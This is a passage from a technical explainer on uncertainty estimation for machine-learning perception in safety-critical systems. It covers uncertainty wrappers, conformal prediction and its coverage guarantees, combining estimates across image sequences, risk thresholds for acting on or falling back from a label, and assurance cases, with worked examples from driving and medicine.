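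The combined risk score is not a probability. With p as the average predicted probability of error, it is

risk score = p + H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a predicted failure probability of p = 30%, the score is 0.30 + 0.88 = 1.18, and for p = 100% it is 1 + 0 = 1. An input on which the classifier is certain to fail therefore ranks as less risky than one with a 30% chance of failure. The score peaks at p = 67%, so this matters little if the predictors rarely give higher probabilities. Using p alone, calibrated on fresh data, would still work better in a car. Training the failure predictors on fresh data would also avoid the problem of memorised training cases, which affects the trees in some wrappers too.

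### Using the model's score as one more factor

Engineers can combine the two approaches by using the model's own score as an input to the outside estimator. Küchler, Kröll and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation*, for photographs of damaged cars that people send to insurers. Their network divides each photograph into segments and labels each as one of 70 car parts. Reflections, dirt and poor lighting cause mistakes, such as labelling a dirty wheel rim as an air intake.

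The researchers calculated four measures of uncertainty from the network for every pixel. Three use the softmax scores: 1 minus the highest score, the gap between the two highest scores, and the entropy. The fourth measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to fit the network's own answer better. They averaged each measure over a segment, added the segment's size and predicted label, and trained a separate set of decision trees to predict whether more than half of the segment was correct. They trained the trees on about 3,000 labelled photographs and tested them on about 1,000 others.

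The AUROC was about 0.89 with the network's own measures alone, and adding the size and the label raised it to 0.915. Removing the segments with high predicted risk cut the number of wrong segments by 77% but also removed some correct ones. The network did not change, and the extra computing time was small. The result is a ranking, so an insurer that wanted a probability of error would still have to calibrate it.

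An uncertainty wrapper can include the score in its tree in the same way. Suppose 600 of the invented classifier's 800 rainy daylight images have scores above 0.95 and contain 12 errors, while the other 200 contain 48. Without the score, the upper bound on the error rate is 9.9% for all 800 at 99% confidence. Splitting the images by score lowers the bound to 3.8% for the 600 and raises it to 32% for the 200. Because the bounds come from counted errors, they are valid even if the scores are badly calibrated.

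Including the network's score makes the tree harder to check. An engineer can explain why more rain means more errors and can compare the rain sensor with another instrument. A split at a score of 0.95 can't be explained this way, because nobody can readily tell why the network gave one image 0.94 and another 0.96. If the score predicts errors better than rain does, CART may also split by score first and leave rain out. Nothing in the tree would then show if the scores became less trustworthy in heavier rain than the calibration data contained. Engineers can reduce this problem by splitting by weather and light first and using the score only within the resulting regions.

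The timeseries version of the wrapper gets some of the same benefit without using the network's scores. Groß and colleagues added four factors based on earlier pictures of the same sign: how many pictures there are, how many different answers the classifier has given, what share of its answers agree with the combined answer, and how certain the wrapper was about those that agree. If the classifier answered "50" for four of five pictures and "80" for the other, the share is 80%. An engineer can understand a split on that share, and a supplier has to reveal only the labels.

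## What can be guaranteed for a single case?

However finely engineers divide the images, each bound from an uncertainty wrapper still describes a group. A passenger would prefer a guarantee for the image now in front of the camera. Whether one is possible depends on what the guarantee covers. Let X be the input, Y the right answer and C(X) the set of answers that a method returns. With a target of 95%, the method could be right:

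- on average over all inputs: P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 95%
- on average within each named group G, such as rainy night images: P(Y in C(X) | X in G) ≥ 95%
- for each exact input x: P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 95%

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Predicted ranges that are right for 95% of all patients may still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. A guarantee for each exact input would rule this out.

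### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction provides the guarantee on average, whatever the model. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, needs a finished model and n calibration cases:

1. For each calibration case, calculate a score that is high when the model did badly on the right answer. For a classifier, 1 minus the softmax score of the right label will do.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × target, rounded up.
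3. For a new input, calculate the same score for every possible label and return all labels that score no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose there are nine calibration images and the target is 80%. The scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.62 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.62, and the method returns every label with a softmax score of at least 0.38. Three new images might give:

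| New image | "30" | "80" | "Stop" | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | stop |
| Blurred | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 30, 80 |
| Very dark | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | empty |

An empty set is always wrong, but it at least warns that no label fits well.

If the nine calibration images and the new one come from the same source in random order, the new image's score for its right label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The set contains the right label exactly when that rank is 8 or lower, which has a probability of 80%. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier, so a poor one gets the same coverage, meaning the same share of sets that contain the right label, but its sets are larger.

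Nine images are too few for a 95% target. The method would need the tenth score, but there are only nine, so it has to return every label. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% target requires at least 99.

### What the average leaves open

In the invented example, 2% of the test images show rainy nights. A 95% guarantee allows 5% of the prediction sets to miss the right label, so they could miss it on every rainy-night image and still meet the target by including it for about 97% of the other images.

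A less extreme pattern is more likely. With a target of 99%, the sets may miss 100 of the 10,000 labels. If 20 of the misses are on clear images, 20 on rainy daylight images and 60 on rainy night images, coverage is 99.8%, 97.5% and 70% respectively. A car on a rainy night then has 70% coverage for the whole drive. Taylor and colleagues note that weather persists for minutes, so the images a car meets are not a random draw from the calibration data.

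Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested these predictors on 4,601 emails. The target error rate was 5%, and the average over eight random splits of the data was 5.75%. But the prediction sets left out the correct label for 9.06% of spam messages and only 3.64% of genuine ones.

Much larger gaps appear when researchers group inputs by difficulty. In *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, Jang and Lee (2025) tested nine classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They added slight noise to each photograph and measured how much the classifier's output changed, assuming that an unstable output indicates a hard image. They sorted 20,000 test images by this measure and divided them into 50 groups of 400.

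A standard conformal method came close to its 90% coverage target overall. In the worst of the 50 groups, coverage was off by 30 percentage points on average across the classifiers, and by 46 points for one of them. These gaps must be shortfalls, because coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so coverage in that classifier's worst group was only about 44%. The classifier was one of the most accurate tested, right on 88% of the images. Its high accuracy can help explain the shortfall, because a classifier that is nearly 90% accurate can reach a 90% target with hardly any sets of more than one label, so its hard images get small sets too.

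### Why no useful method covers each exact input

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that a guarantee for each exact input is useless if it has to hold for every possible distribution of the data, because the ranges for numerical predictions would have to be infinitely long. Vovk proved a version for classification, in which each label, however implausible, must be in the set with a probability of at least 95% at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. With the 43 German signs in the earlier benchmark, the average set would contain at least 40.85 signs.

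The proof compares two imaginary worlds:

1. Suppose that a method leaves the label "80" out of its sets for certain images 10% of the time, depending on which calibration data it happened to get.
2. Choose a tiny group of these images, with a total probability of one in a billion. The chance that 10,000 labelled images include even one of them is about 1 in 100,000.
3. Imagine a second world that differs from the first in one respect, which is that every image in the tiny group shows an 80.
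4. The labelled data are almost certain to look the same in both worlds, so the method still leaves out "80" for these images about 10% of the time.
5. In the second world, each of these omissions is an error. Coverage for these images is about 90%, and the 95% guarantee fails.

Since the developers cannot know which world they are in, the method must include each label at least 95% of the time. Vovk notes that a method can do this without looking at the image, by returning all labels 95% of the time and none the other 5%.

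The result affects the uncertainty wrapper too. The risk of error for one exact image is the average of the right-or-wrong mark over identical images. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that similar limits apply to such averages. The two worlds show why. If the classifier answers "30" for the images in the tiny group, it is wrong on all of them in the second world, so the only safe upper bound on the risk is 100%.

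Developers can get around the proof in two ways. If an input recurs often, as it might in a machine with only a few settings, they can count the errors on it. They can also assume that the right answers change only gradually from one input to the next. Under assumptions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman built a method whose coverage approaches the target at every input as the amount of data grows. But nobody can verify the assumption from a finite sample, and it is doubtful for photographs, since changing a few pixels can turn a 30 into an 80.

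### Every group, or only some groups

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would help. They required 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the cases, whatever its members have in common, instead of at every exact input. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall target to 99.5%. Even if all the misses fall in one group with a 10% share, the miss rate there is 0.5% / 10% = 5%.

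They proved that essentially no method can do better than this, measured by the average width of the predicted ranges. Protecting every group with a 2% share, such as the rainy nights, would require an overall target of 99.9%. The sets would then be larger on clear images too, where the extra size isn't needed.

The difficulty is that "every" group includes arbitrary collections of images with nothing in common. Barber and colleagues therefore also considered restricted families of groups, such as all groups of similar cases. They measured a family's complexity by the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. If similar cases are those within some distance of a central point, the complexity is one more than the number of measurements per case.

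With n labelled cases, a complexity of 2n + 2 or more again leaves only the crude solution. Useful guarantees become possible once the number of labelled cases in the smallest group is much larger than the complexity. A colour image of 40 by 40 pixels consists of 4,800 numbers, so 2,000 labelled images would be far too few to protect all groups of images with similar pixels. If developers instead describe each image by its rain, light and distance, the complexity is only four. This is a good reason to use quality factors, regardless of how well they predict errors.

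### Guarantees for named groups

The simplest family is a short list of groups that do not overlap. Developers apply the three steps of conformal prediction to each group separately, so rainy night images get their own cut-off, calculated from the rainy night calibration data. Vovk proved that the guarantee then holds within each group. In the email test, separate cut-offs brought the error rates to 5.10% for genuine messages and 5.15% for spam.

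Lei and Wasserman explain that a guarantee can hold for a group of inputs because the group has a positive probability, so developers can observe it repeatedly. The same guarantee is not possible for an exact input, such as a particular photograph, because it never recurs. The wrapper's binomial bound for a region also relies on developers being able to observe the region repeatedly.

The main drawback is the amount of data required. A target of 99% requires at least 99 calibration cases in each group. If 2% of images come from rainy nights, developers would have to collect nearly 5,000 random images to get 99 of them. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 cases. Even more data is needed when each possible answer forms its own group, since a classifier for 43 signs then needs 43 sets of calibration data. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for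 valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes a compromise that pools similar classes, which requires less data but weakens the guarantee for each class.

### The luck of the calibration sample

Even the guarantee on average may not hold for a particular calibration sample, because it averages over calibration samples as well as inputs. Developers draw one sample, calculate one cut-off and use it for years. If the sample contains too many easy images, the cut-off is too low and coverage stays below the target.

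*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the coverage that developers actually achieve can vary when the dataset is small. If the cut-off is the score in position m of n, and the scores vary continuously, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1. The standard guarantee comes from the average of this distribution, m / (n + 1). In the example with nine images, m is 8 and the average is 80%, but there is a 7% chance that the true coverage is below 60%.

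With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, about 46% of calibration samples give coverage below 90%, and about 10% give coverage below 86%. More calibration data narrow the spread of coverage but don't much change how often it falls below the target. With 1,000 cases, nearly half of the samples still give coverage below 90%, but the lowest 10% now fall below about 89% instead of 86%.

A single shortfall of a few points may be tolerable, but with many groups, some shortfall is almost certain. If ten groups have 100 calibration cases each, and each group has about a 54% chance of reaching 90%, the chance that all ten do is about 0.54¹⁰, or 0.2%.

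Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose choosing a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then raising the cut-off until coverage reaches the minimum with that confidence. With 100 cases, a minimum of 90% and 95% confidence, the cut-off is the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. Average coverage rises to about 95%, so most users get larger sets than they need.

This is the same kind of guarantee that the wrapper gives for a region's error rate. Vovk had already derived it for conformal prediction in 2012, and noted how closely it resembles the binomial bound for errors on held-out data. It takes several times as many cases. The table gives the smallest number per group with which a method can return anything less than the full list of labels:

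| Coverage | On average over calibration samples | With 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 4,603 |

With 459 cases, the cut-off is the largest score. One mislabelled image could therefore make every set in the group very large, so developers need more cases in practice.

### Which groups to choose

Weather is an obvious way to define groups. *Group Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration* (2023) applies conformal prediction to photographs of crops and weeds, with groups based on records of the environment and climate in each picture. Taylor and colleagues also used weather as the basis for their separate detection thresholds. Their method is conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the frequency of wrong sets. For each kind of weather, they chose the highest confidence threshold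 for which

n/(n + 1) × average share of objects missed + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 20%

where n is the number of calibration images in that weather.

On the driving images of BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The guarantee was valid, but the detector was not good enough at night to make it useful, since a car that braked for every false alarm could not drive.

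Groups can also come from the model's behaviour. Jang and Lee used their noise test to sort calibration images into 10 to 30 groups by how unstable the classifier's output was, and gave each group its own cut-off. With a target of 90%, the average gap in the worst of the 50 test groups fell from 30 percentage points to 5. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points in the worst of 50 groups of 400 images, so little of the original problem remained. The sets were somewhat larger than those of the standard method.

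The noise test needs no list of weather conditions, and it might also detect a sticker that nobody thought of. However, the model has to process several noisy copies of every image, and its output can be stable but wrong. In a second test, which predicted patients' vision from photographs of their retinas, some groups had few calibration cases, so the predicted ranges were wider than necessary.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) focuses on cases where a classifier is confident but wrong. Its method adjusts coverage according to the classifier's confidence and a separate trust score, which estimates how far the classifier departs from the best possible one. On several image datasets, this generally improved coverage within classes and within demographic groups. Developers who need a guarantee for a particular class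 or demographic group can instead set a separate cut-off for it.

Groups with sharp boundaries make the cut-off jump from one group to the next, just as a decision tree's estimates do. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a more general requirement that avoids it. Let w(X) be a weight that depends on the input. Coverage is exactly 95% at every input if

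E[w(X) × (hit − 0.95)] = 0

for every possible weight function w, where "hit" is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if not. That is impossible to guarantee, but developers can require it for a limited family of weights. If w is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the formula is the guarantee for that group. A weight that falls gradually with distance instead allows the cut-off to change smoothly. MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction, includes a method that corrects the cut-off in this spirit. In its demonstration, the sets became larger for the hardest group and smaller for the easier ones.

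### A set of answers or a probability for one answer

Conformal prediction lets developers choose in advance how often its set of possible answers should contain the right one, and the size of the set depends on the input. An uncertainty wrapper instead keeps the model's single label as the answer and attaches a risk estimate that varies with the input.

| | Conformal prediction | Uncertainty wrapper |
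|---|---|---|
| Developers choose | Coverage, such as 95% | Confidence level of the bound, such as 99% |
| Result for a clear image | 30 | 30, with a risk of at most 0.70% |
| Result for a rainy daylight image | 30 or 80 | 30, with a risk of at most 9.9% |
| Usual guarantee | On average over all inputs | For each region |
| Usually needs from the model | A score for every label | Only the label |

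The set is more useful than the wrapper when the alternatives matter. A car that receives "30 or 80" can drive at 30, which is safe in either case. The wrapper would only indicate that "30" may be wrong.

A prediction set does not give the risk of error for a particular image. With a target of 95%, the 5% error rate is an average over sets of all sizes, so the risk for a set with one label may be different. For example, if 80% of the sets contain one label and are wrong 2% of the time, and the other 20% contain two labels and are wrong 17% of the time, the overall error rate is 5%. A car that may act only when the risk is below 1% cannot use either kind of set without further measurements.

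Sets are also less informative when there are few possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, a set containing both answers shows that the prediction is uncertain but not how uncertain. Jöckel and colleagues chose the wrapper over conformal prediction in their blood-cell study because each network answered a yes-or-no question and they wanted an uncertainty for the single answer it gave.

In the 2023 comparison by Jöckel and colleagues, the wrapper did better on single answers, as expected, because conformal prediction was not designed to produce a probability for one answer. For sets of answers, a new combination of the wrapper and conformal prediction outperformed the other methods on adaptivity, meaning that harder inputs get larger sets, and on how well coverage held up within parts of the data.

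The most direct way to build such a combination is to use the regions of the wrapper's tree as the named groups and calibrate a separate cut-off for each. The car could then receive a label, an upper bound on its risk and a set of alternatives, all valid for images from the same region. Both guarantees would still depend on the car staying within the target application scope.

For the invented classifier's 200 rainy night images and a 99% target, the cut-off would be the second-highest score. If the classifier is often confidently wrong on such images, that score is close to 1 and the set may contain most of the 43 signs. The car can do little with a list that long, so the wrapper's bound of 55.9% is then more practical.

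## How should the surrounding system use the estimates?

A car's camera usually takes several pictures of a sign as the car approaches, perhaps ten or more, and the classifier returns a label and an uncertainty estimate for each. The car's designers have to decide how to combine these into one label and one estimate, and what the car should do at each level of risk.

### Ten pictures of the same sign

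Fog, a dirty lens or a sticker usually affects the whole series of pictures, so a classifier that misreads the first picture will probably misread the others too. Suppose that all ten pictures get the label "30", each with an estimated 10% risk of error. Treating the errors as independent would put the probability that all ten labels are wrong at 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is too low to be credible.

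Suppose instead that 8% of signs are so dirty that the classifier misreads every picture of them, and that it misreads each picture of the other signs independently with probability 2.2%. The risk for a single picture is still about 10%, but the chance that all ten labels are wrong is now about 8%, which is 800 million times the product of the ten individual risks.

Groß and colleagues compare three simple rules for combining the estimates u₁ to uₙ:

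- Product: u = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- Minimum: u = the lowest of the estimates
- Maximum: u = the highest of the estimates

The product rule fails when errors persist, and it also ignores whether the labels agree. If one picture gives "50" and the next "80", each with an uncertainty of 10%, the product is 1%. But at least one label must be wrong, and there is no reason to prefer either, so the risk is at least 50% whichever one the car chooses.

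The minimum rule does not assume independence, but it works only if the estimates are never too low. Suppose the true risk is 10% for every picture, and each estimate is equally likely to be 7%, 10% or 13%, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of ten is 7% about 98% of the time.

The maximum rule protects against low estimates, but it lets one bad picture determine the result. If the first, distant picture has an uncertainty of 40%, the combined estimate cannot fall below 40% even after nine sharp close-ups.

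Robotics has the same problem with measured quantities. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends conservative methods such as covariance intersection for combining estimates from outside sources. Suppose two sensors each measure a distance with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If their errors were independent, averaging the readings would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4 metres. Covariance intersection leaves it at 2 metres, which is valid even if both sensors make the same error.

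### Voting, and a wrapper that remembers

Groß and colleagues tested the three rules on the traffic-sign series described earlier, using ten consecutive pictures from each. They combined the labels by majority vote and let the most recent label break ties. Voting cannot change the answer for the first two pictures, because any disagreement between two labels is a tie.

Voting lowered the average error rate across all ten positions from 7.89% to 5.57%. At the tenth picture the rate was 3.69%, partly because the sign was larger by then. If each picture had an independent 7.89% chance of error, a vote among ten would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because errors tend to persist from one picture to the next.

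To estimate the risk that the voted label is wrong, the researchers used the timeseries-aware wrapper, whose tree adds the four factors introduced earlier. Suppose three pictures give the labels "30", "80" and "80", with uncertainties of 20%, 10% and 5%. The vote returns "80", and the four factors are:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of labels that agree with the vote | 2/3 |
| Number of pictures | 3 |
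| Number of different labels | 2 |
| Cumulative certainty, the sum of 1 − u over the labels that agree | 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85 |

This wrapper needs no formula for how errors depend on one another, because developers count how often the voted label was wrong in calibration series with similar factors. That count already includes persistent errors. If the classifier keeps giving the same label in fog but is often wrong, the bound for that region will be high.

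The table gives the Brier score, which is lower for better estimates, and the overconfidence:

| Answer and estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single picture, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, estimate from the latest picture | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, minimum | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, timeseries-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

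Slightly more than half of the improvement from 0.0661 to 0.0356 comes from voting alone, because the voted labels are wrong less often. The rest comes from the new factors.

The product rule has a slightly better Brier score than the latest picture's estimate but about 140 times the overconfidence, so a designer who looked only at the Brier score might choose a dangerous rule. The maximum rule is safe but uninformative, with a worse Brier score than the 0.0526 an estimator would get by always giving the average risk. The minimum rule was also at a disadvantage in this test, because the lowest estimate may belong to a picture whose label was outvoted.

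The timeseries-aware wrapper's lowest bound was 0.72% and applied to 65.9% of cases, though it may be somewhat too low for the reasons given earlier. The ordinary wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to just over half that share of cases.

Most of the benefit came from one simple factor, the share of agreeing labels. Adding it alone lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370. Adding cumulative certainty as well lowered the score to 0.0356, as good as using all four factors. The number of pictures did not help on its own.

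The benchmark photographs were already sorted by sign. A car needs a tracker to decide which pictures show the same sign, and the wrapper has to clear its memory when a new sign appears. If the tracker confuses two neighbouring signs, the car may count predictions for one in the vote on the other. The published error rates do not include such mistakes.

### When is an answer good enough to act on?

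A car that does not trust a label has to do something else, such as slow down, and that also has a cost. Let W be the cost of acting on a wrong label, F the cost of the fallback, and r the probability that the fallback leads to the same harm anyway. Acting on the label costs uW on average, and the fallback costs F + rW. The car should therefore act on the label when

u < F/W + r

Suppose that slowing down costs 1 unit, acting on a wrong label costs 100, and slowing down always prevents the harm, so that r = 0. The limit is then 1%. Of the invented classifier's three regions, only clear images have a bound below this, at 0.70%, so the car acts only on those. For the 10,000 test images, the total costs are:

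| Policy | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always act on the label | 200 errors × 100 | 20,000 |
| Always slow down | 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 |
| Act only if the bound is below 1% | 45 errors × 100 + 1,000 × 1 | 5,500 |

Using an upper bound instead of the observed rate can itself increase the total loss. If slowing down lost only 0.6 units, the limit would be 0.6%. The observed rate of 0.5% on clear images would justify acting, but the bound of 0.70% would not. The system would then slow down for all 9,000 clear images and lose 5,400 units, instead of the 4,500 it would lose to errors. Designers of a safety function may accept this because the true rate could be higher than the observed one, but designers of a music recommender would not.

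Designers also can't easily put a price on a death, so safety standards often set a maximum probability of failure instead. The calculation is still useful for comparing fallbacks that all meet the standard.

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a similar rule in medicine. Dutch researchers applied it retrospectively to 41,469 breast-screening exams. When an AI model was certain, it alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. The model decided 38% of the cases, and the cancer detection rate was practically the same as when two radiologists read every exam (6.6 versus 6.7 per 1,000 exams).

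The researchers used the model's own scores to measure uncertainty, and those scores separated easier cases from harder ones. The model's AUROC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not. It would still have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found, in an exam it rated as certain. Exams of younger women with dense breasts were more likely to go to the radiologists, so the rule saves less work on their exams. The results come from past exams, and the researchers say that measuring the effect on reading time would ideally take a prospective trial.

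### The trouble with acting only on low estimates

A limit on the estimated risk lets through cases whose risk is low, but also cases whose risk has been underestimated. Upper bounds calculated from fresh data greatly reduce this problem. As explained earlier, they do not remove it, especially if the car can choose among many regions or, as under the minimum rule, among many pictures.

The most direct check is to apply the whole decision rule to new labelled cases and count the errors among the answers it accepts. The mammography researchers did this by dividing the women into two equal groups. They chose the limits using one group and tested them on the other. A car maker who adjusts the limit after seeing the test results needs another set of cases to test the new limit.

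### What to do with a doubtful answer

Kläs and colleagues list several alternatives to acting on a doubtful label. The car can switch to a less capable algorithm that has been proven safe, slow down, ask the driver to take over, or perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. It could also consult another source of information.

The alternatives suit different situations. Slowing down gives the car time to take more pictures and makes a collision less severe, but it may surprise the driver behind. A driver who has been reading a book can't take over in half a second. A simpler algorithm could assume the lowest speed limit permitted on that type of road, which is safe in most traffic but tiresome if the car does it often.

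Another source helps only if it tends to be right when the first one is wrong. A second camera behind the same dirty windscreen adds little. A digital map of speed limits does not depend on the weather, though it may be out of date.

Consulting another source also takes time, and the answer may not matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, simulated a car that could ask a large AI model in a data centre about objects it did not recognise. The car's software generated several plausible versions of the scene, planned a route through each, and estimated how much better the route would be if it knew which version was true. It asked only if the expected gain was large enough and the reply would arrive before the car reached the obstacle. The car would not ask about an unidentified object on a distant pavement, however uncertain its label, because it would take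 the same route whatever the object was.

On one simulated route of about 110 metres, this car made two requests and finished in 22.4 seconds. A car that made requests at fixed intervals made four and took 24.1 seconds. One that made none took 25.9 seconds because it steered around every unknown object. The reported 50% reduction in requests is the drop from four to two on this route, so it gives little idea of the reduction in ordinary traffic.

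A system can also ignore a doubtful answer and rely on what it knew before. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, tested this with simulated agents that use an image classifier to work out their situation. After each image, the agent updates its probability for every possible state s:

new probability of s ∝ classifier's probability of s × probability of s expected from earlier steps

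If the classifier is too uncertain, the agent replaces its output with equal probabilities for all states, so the image changes nothing.

Whether ignoring uncertain images helped depended on the task. At a simulated junction with a traffic light, a strict limit on uncertainty improved the agent's decisions when many images were noisy. On a grid of 25 squares, each identified by a kind of flower, the agent did best when it ignored no images. Schäfers and colleagues suggest that the classifier's output, even when uncertain, was still better than treating all squares as equally likely. That is plausible, because the noise was set so that the classifier was right on about 40% of images, while guessing among 25 squares would be right on 4%.

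At the junction, the classifier was often confidently wrong about noisy images, and no uncertainty threshold could catch those errors. The update formula also multiplies in each new image as if its errors were independent of earlier ones, so persistent fog could make the agent far too confident.

### Replacing a worst-case value

For a measured quantity, designers can often choose a cautious value instead of rejecting the measurement. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) show this for two lorries driving in a platoon, one close behind the other. The follower must leave enough room to stop if the leader brakes as hard as it can. The leader's maximum deceleration is roughly gμ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between its tyres and the road. Underestimating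 μ is therefore the dangerous error.

Without any measurement, the follower must always assume the highest possible friction, here 1.1. Suppose a model estimates 0.64 on a wet road, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the designers accept a risk of one in 100,000 that the value they use is too low. They can proceed in two ways:

- **One value.** The model reports a single value with some margin, such as 0.80, and the probability that the true friction is higher, about 0.07%. This exceeds the limit, so the system discards the value and uses 1.1.
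- **A range of values.** The model reports the probability for every value, and the system picks the lowest value that meets the limit, about 0.85.

At 72 km/h, a leader on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.85 needs about 23.9 metres to stop, compared with 18.5 metres at 1.1. The second method therefore allows the gap to be more than 5 metres shorter.

In either method, the permitted risk can be fixed or depend on the situation. This gives the four patterns that the researchers propose. In their simulation, they allowed a risk of one in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and one in a million otherwise. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average gaps were:

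| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Always assume the highest friction | 14.67 m |
| Model with one uncertainty for all situations | 13.73 m |
| One value, fixed limit | 12.65 m |
| One value, limit depends on supervision | 12.31 m |
| Range of values, fixed limit | 10.64 m |
| Range of values, limit depends on supervision | 10.36 m |

The best method shortened the gap by 4.3 metres, or 29%. With a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the same saving was only 13% of a 33.35-metre gap. Using a range of values instead of a single one accounted for about 2 of the 4.3 metres, and adjusting the limit accounted for only about 0.3.

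These figures show what is possible with perfect uncertainty estimates, because the simulation used the exact bell curves from which it drew the friction values. An uncertainty wrapper would have to establish the risks by counting errors. To show that a risk is no higher than one in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence, developers would need about 690,000 independent, error-free cases in each region, and ten times as many for one in a million. Assuming a bell curve avoids this effort, but the result then depends on whether the curve gives the right probability for extremely rare errors.

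An imprecise model may bring no benefit. If it estimates a friction of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the follower would have to use a value of about 1.33 to meet the limit of one in 100,000. That is above the physical maximum of 1.1, so the follower uses 1.1, as it would without the model.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adopts these patterns for aircraft and describes them as ways to override a doubtful value with a safe one. But adjustable limits can be abused. Groß and colleagues cite a rule in the car-safety standard ISO 26262 against describing situations in so much detail that the safety requirements become too low.

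Several uncertain quantities also have to share the permitted risk. If four of them share 1% equally, each gets 0.25%, so the invented classifier's bound of 0.70% on clear images is no longer low enough. The researchers suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying one limit to the final result, such as the gap. But they leave open how to handle errors that depend on one another, over time or between components.

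### Making the case that the system is safe

Before a safety-critical system goes into use, its developers often have to write an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim. Case-specific bounds can make this argument less dependent on the weather. Suppose the claim is that at most 1% of the labels the car acts on are wrong. If the developers have only an overall error rate, the claim fails, because that rate is 2%, and it rises to 6.6% in the wet November. To be safe in any mix of weather, they would have to assume the worst region's rate everywhere.

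If the car acts only on clear images, the bound is 0.70% in both periods, but the bad weather reduces the share of images on which the car can use the classifier from 90% to 70%. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the wrapper is of practical use in industry because a system that does not always have to assume the worst case can perform better or be available more often.

Kläs and colleagues show how to include warnings in the calculation. They count a failure as a safety violation only if the component gives no warning, because the rest of the system can respond to a warning. Let t be the upper bound on the failure rate within the target application scope, s the probability of being outside it, and d a lower bound on the share of failures that trigger a warning. Then

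P(failure without a warning) ≤ t(1 − s)(1 − d) + s

The published formula differs slightly but gives the same results at the precision used here. In the stop-sign example, the target is 0.2% and s is 0.05%, so without warnings the failure rate within scope must be at most 0.15%. Suppose the classifier misses 200 of 100,000 stop signs and the monitor gives a warning for 85 of those. At 99.99% confidence, d is then about 30%, and the permitted failure rate rises to 0.21%. Adding the GPS check raises it to 0.25%. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, it falls back to 0.15%.

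The total is slightly less certain than its parts. If t and d are each correct with 99.99% confidence, their total is correct with at least 99.98% confidence.

The formula does not include false alarms. A component that attached a warning to every label would have d = 100% and pass this part of the test, but be useless. For the invented classifier, a warning on every rainy image would catch 155 of the 200 errors, but 845 of the 1,000 warnings would be attached to correct labels. Developers therefore need a separate requirement for how often the component must be available.

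The formula also treats every failure with a warning as harmless, which is true only if the fallback works. The argument needs evidence for that as well as for the estimates:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The target for the component is strict enough | An analysis of how its failures could lead to harm |
| The error bounds are valid | Errors counted on new, representative and independent cases |
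| The labels are accurate enough | A sample labelled by several people |
| The car rarely leaves the scope | Driving records and pessimistic expert estimates |
| Warnings catch the stated share of failures | Results of the monitor on known failures |
| The fallback is safe | Tests in the conditions that trigger it |

Kläs and colleagues require developers to meet a numerical target and to show that they have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Without the second requirement, developers could meet a lenient target while leaving faults that would have been easy to fix.

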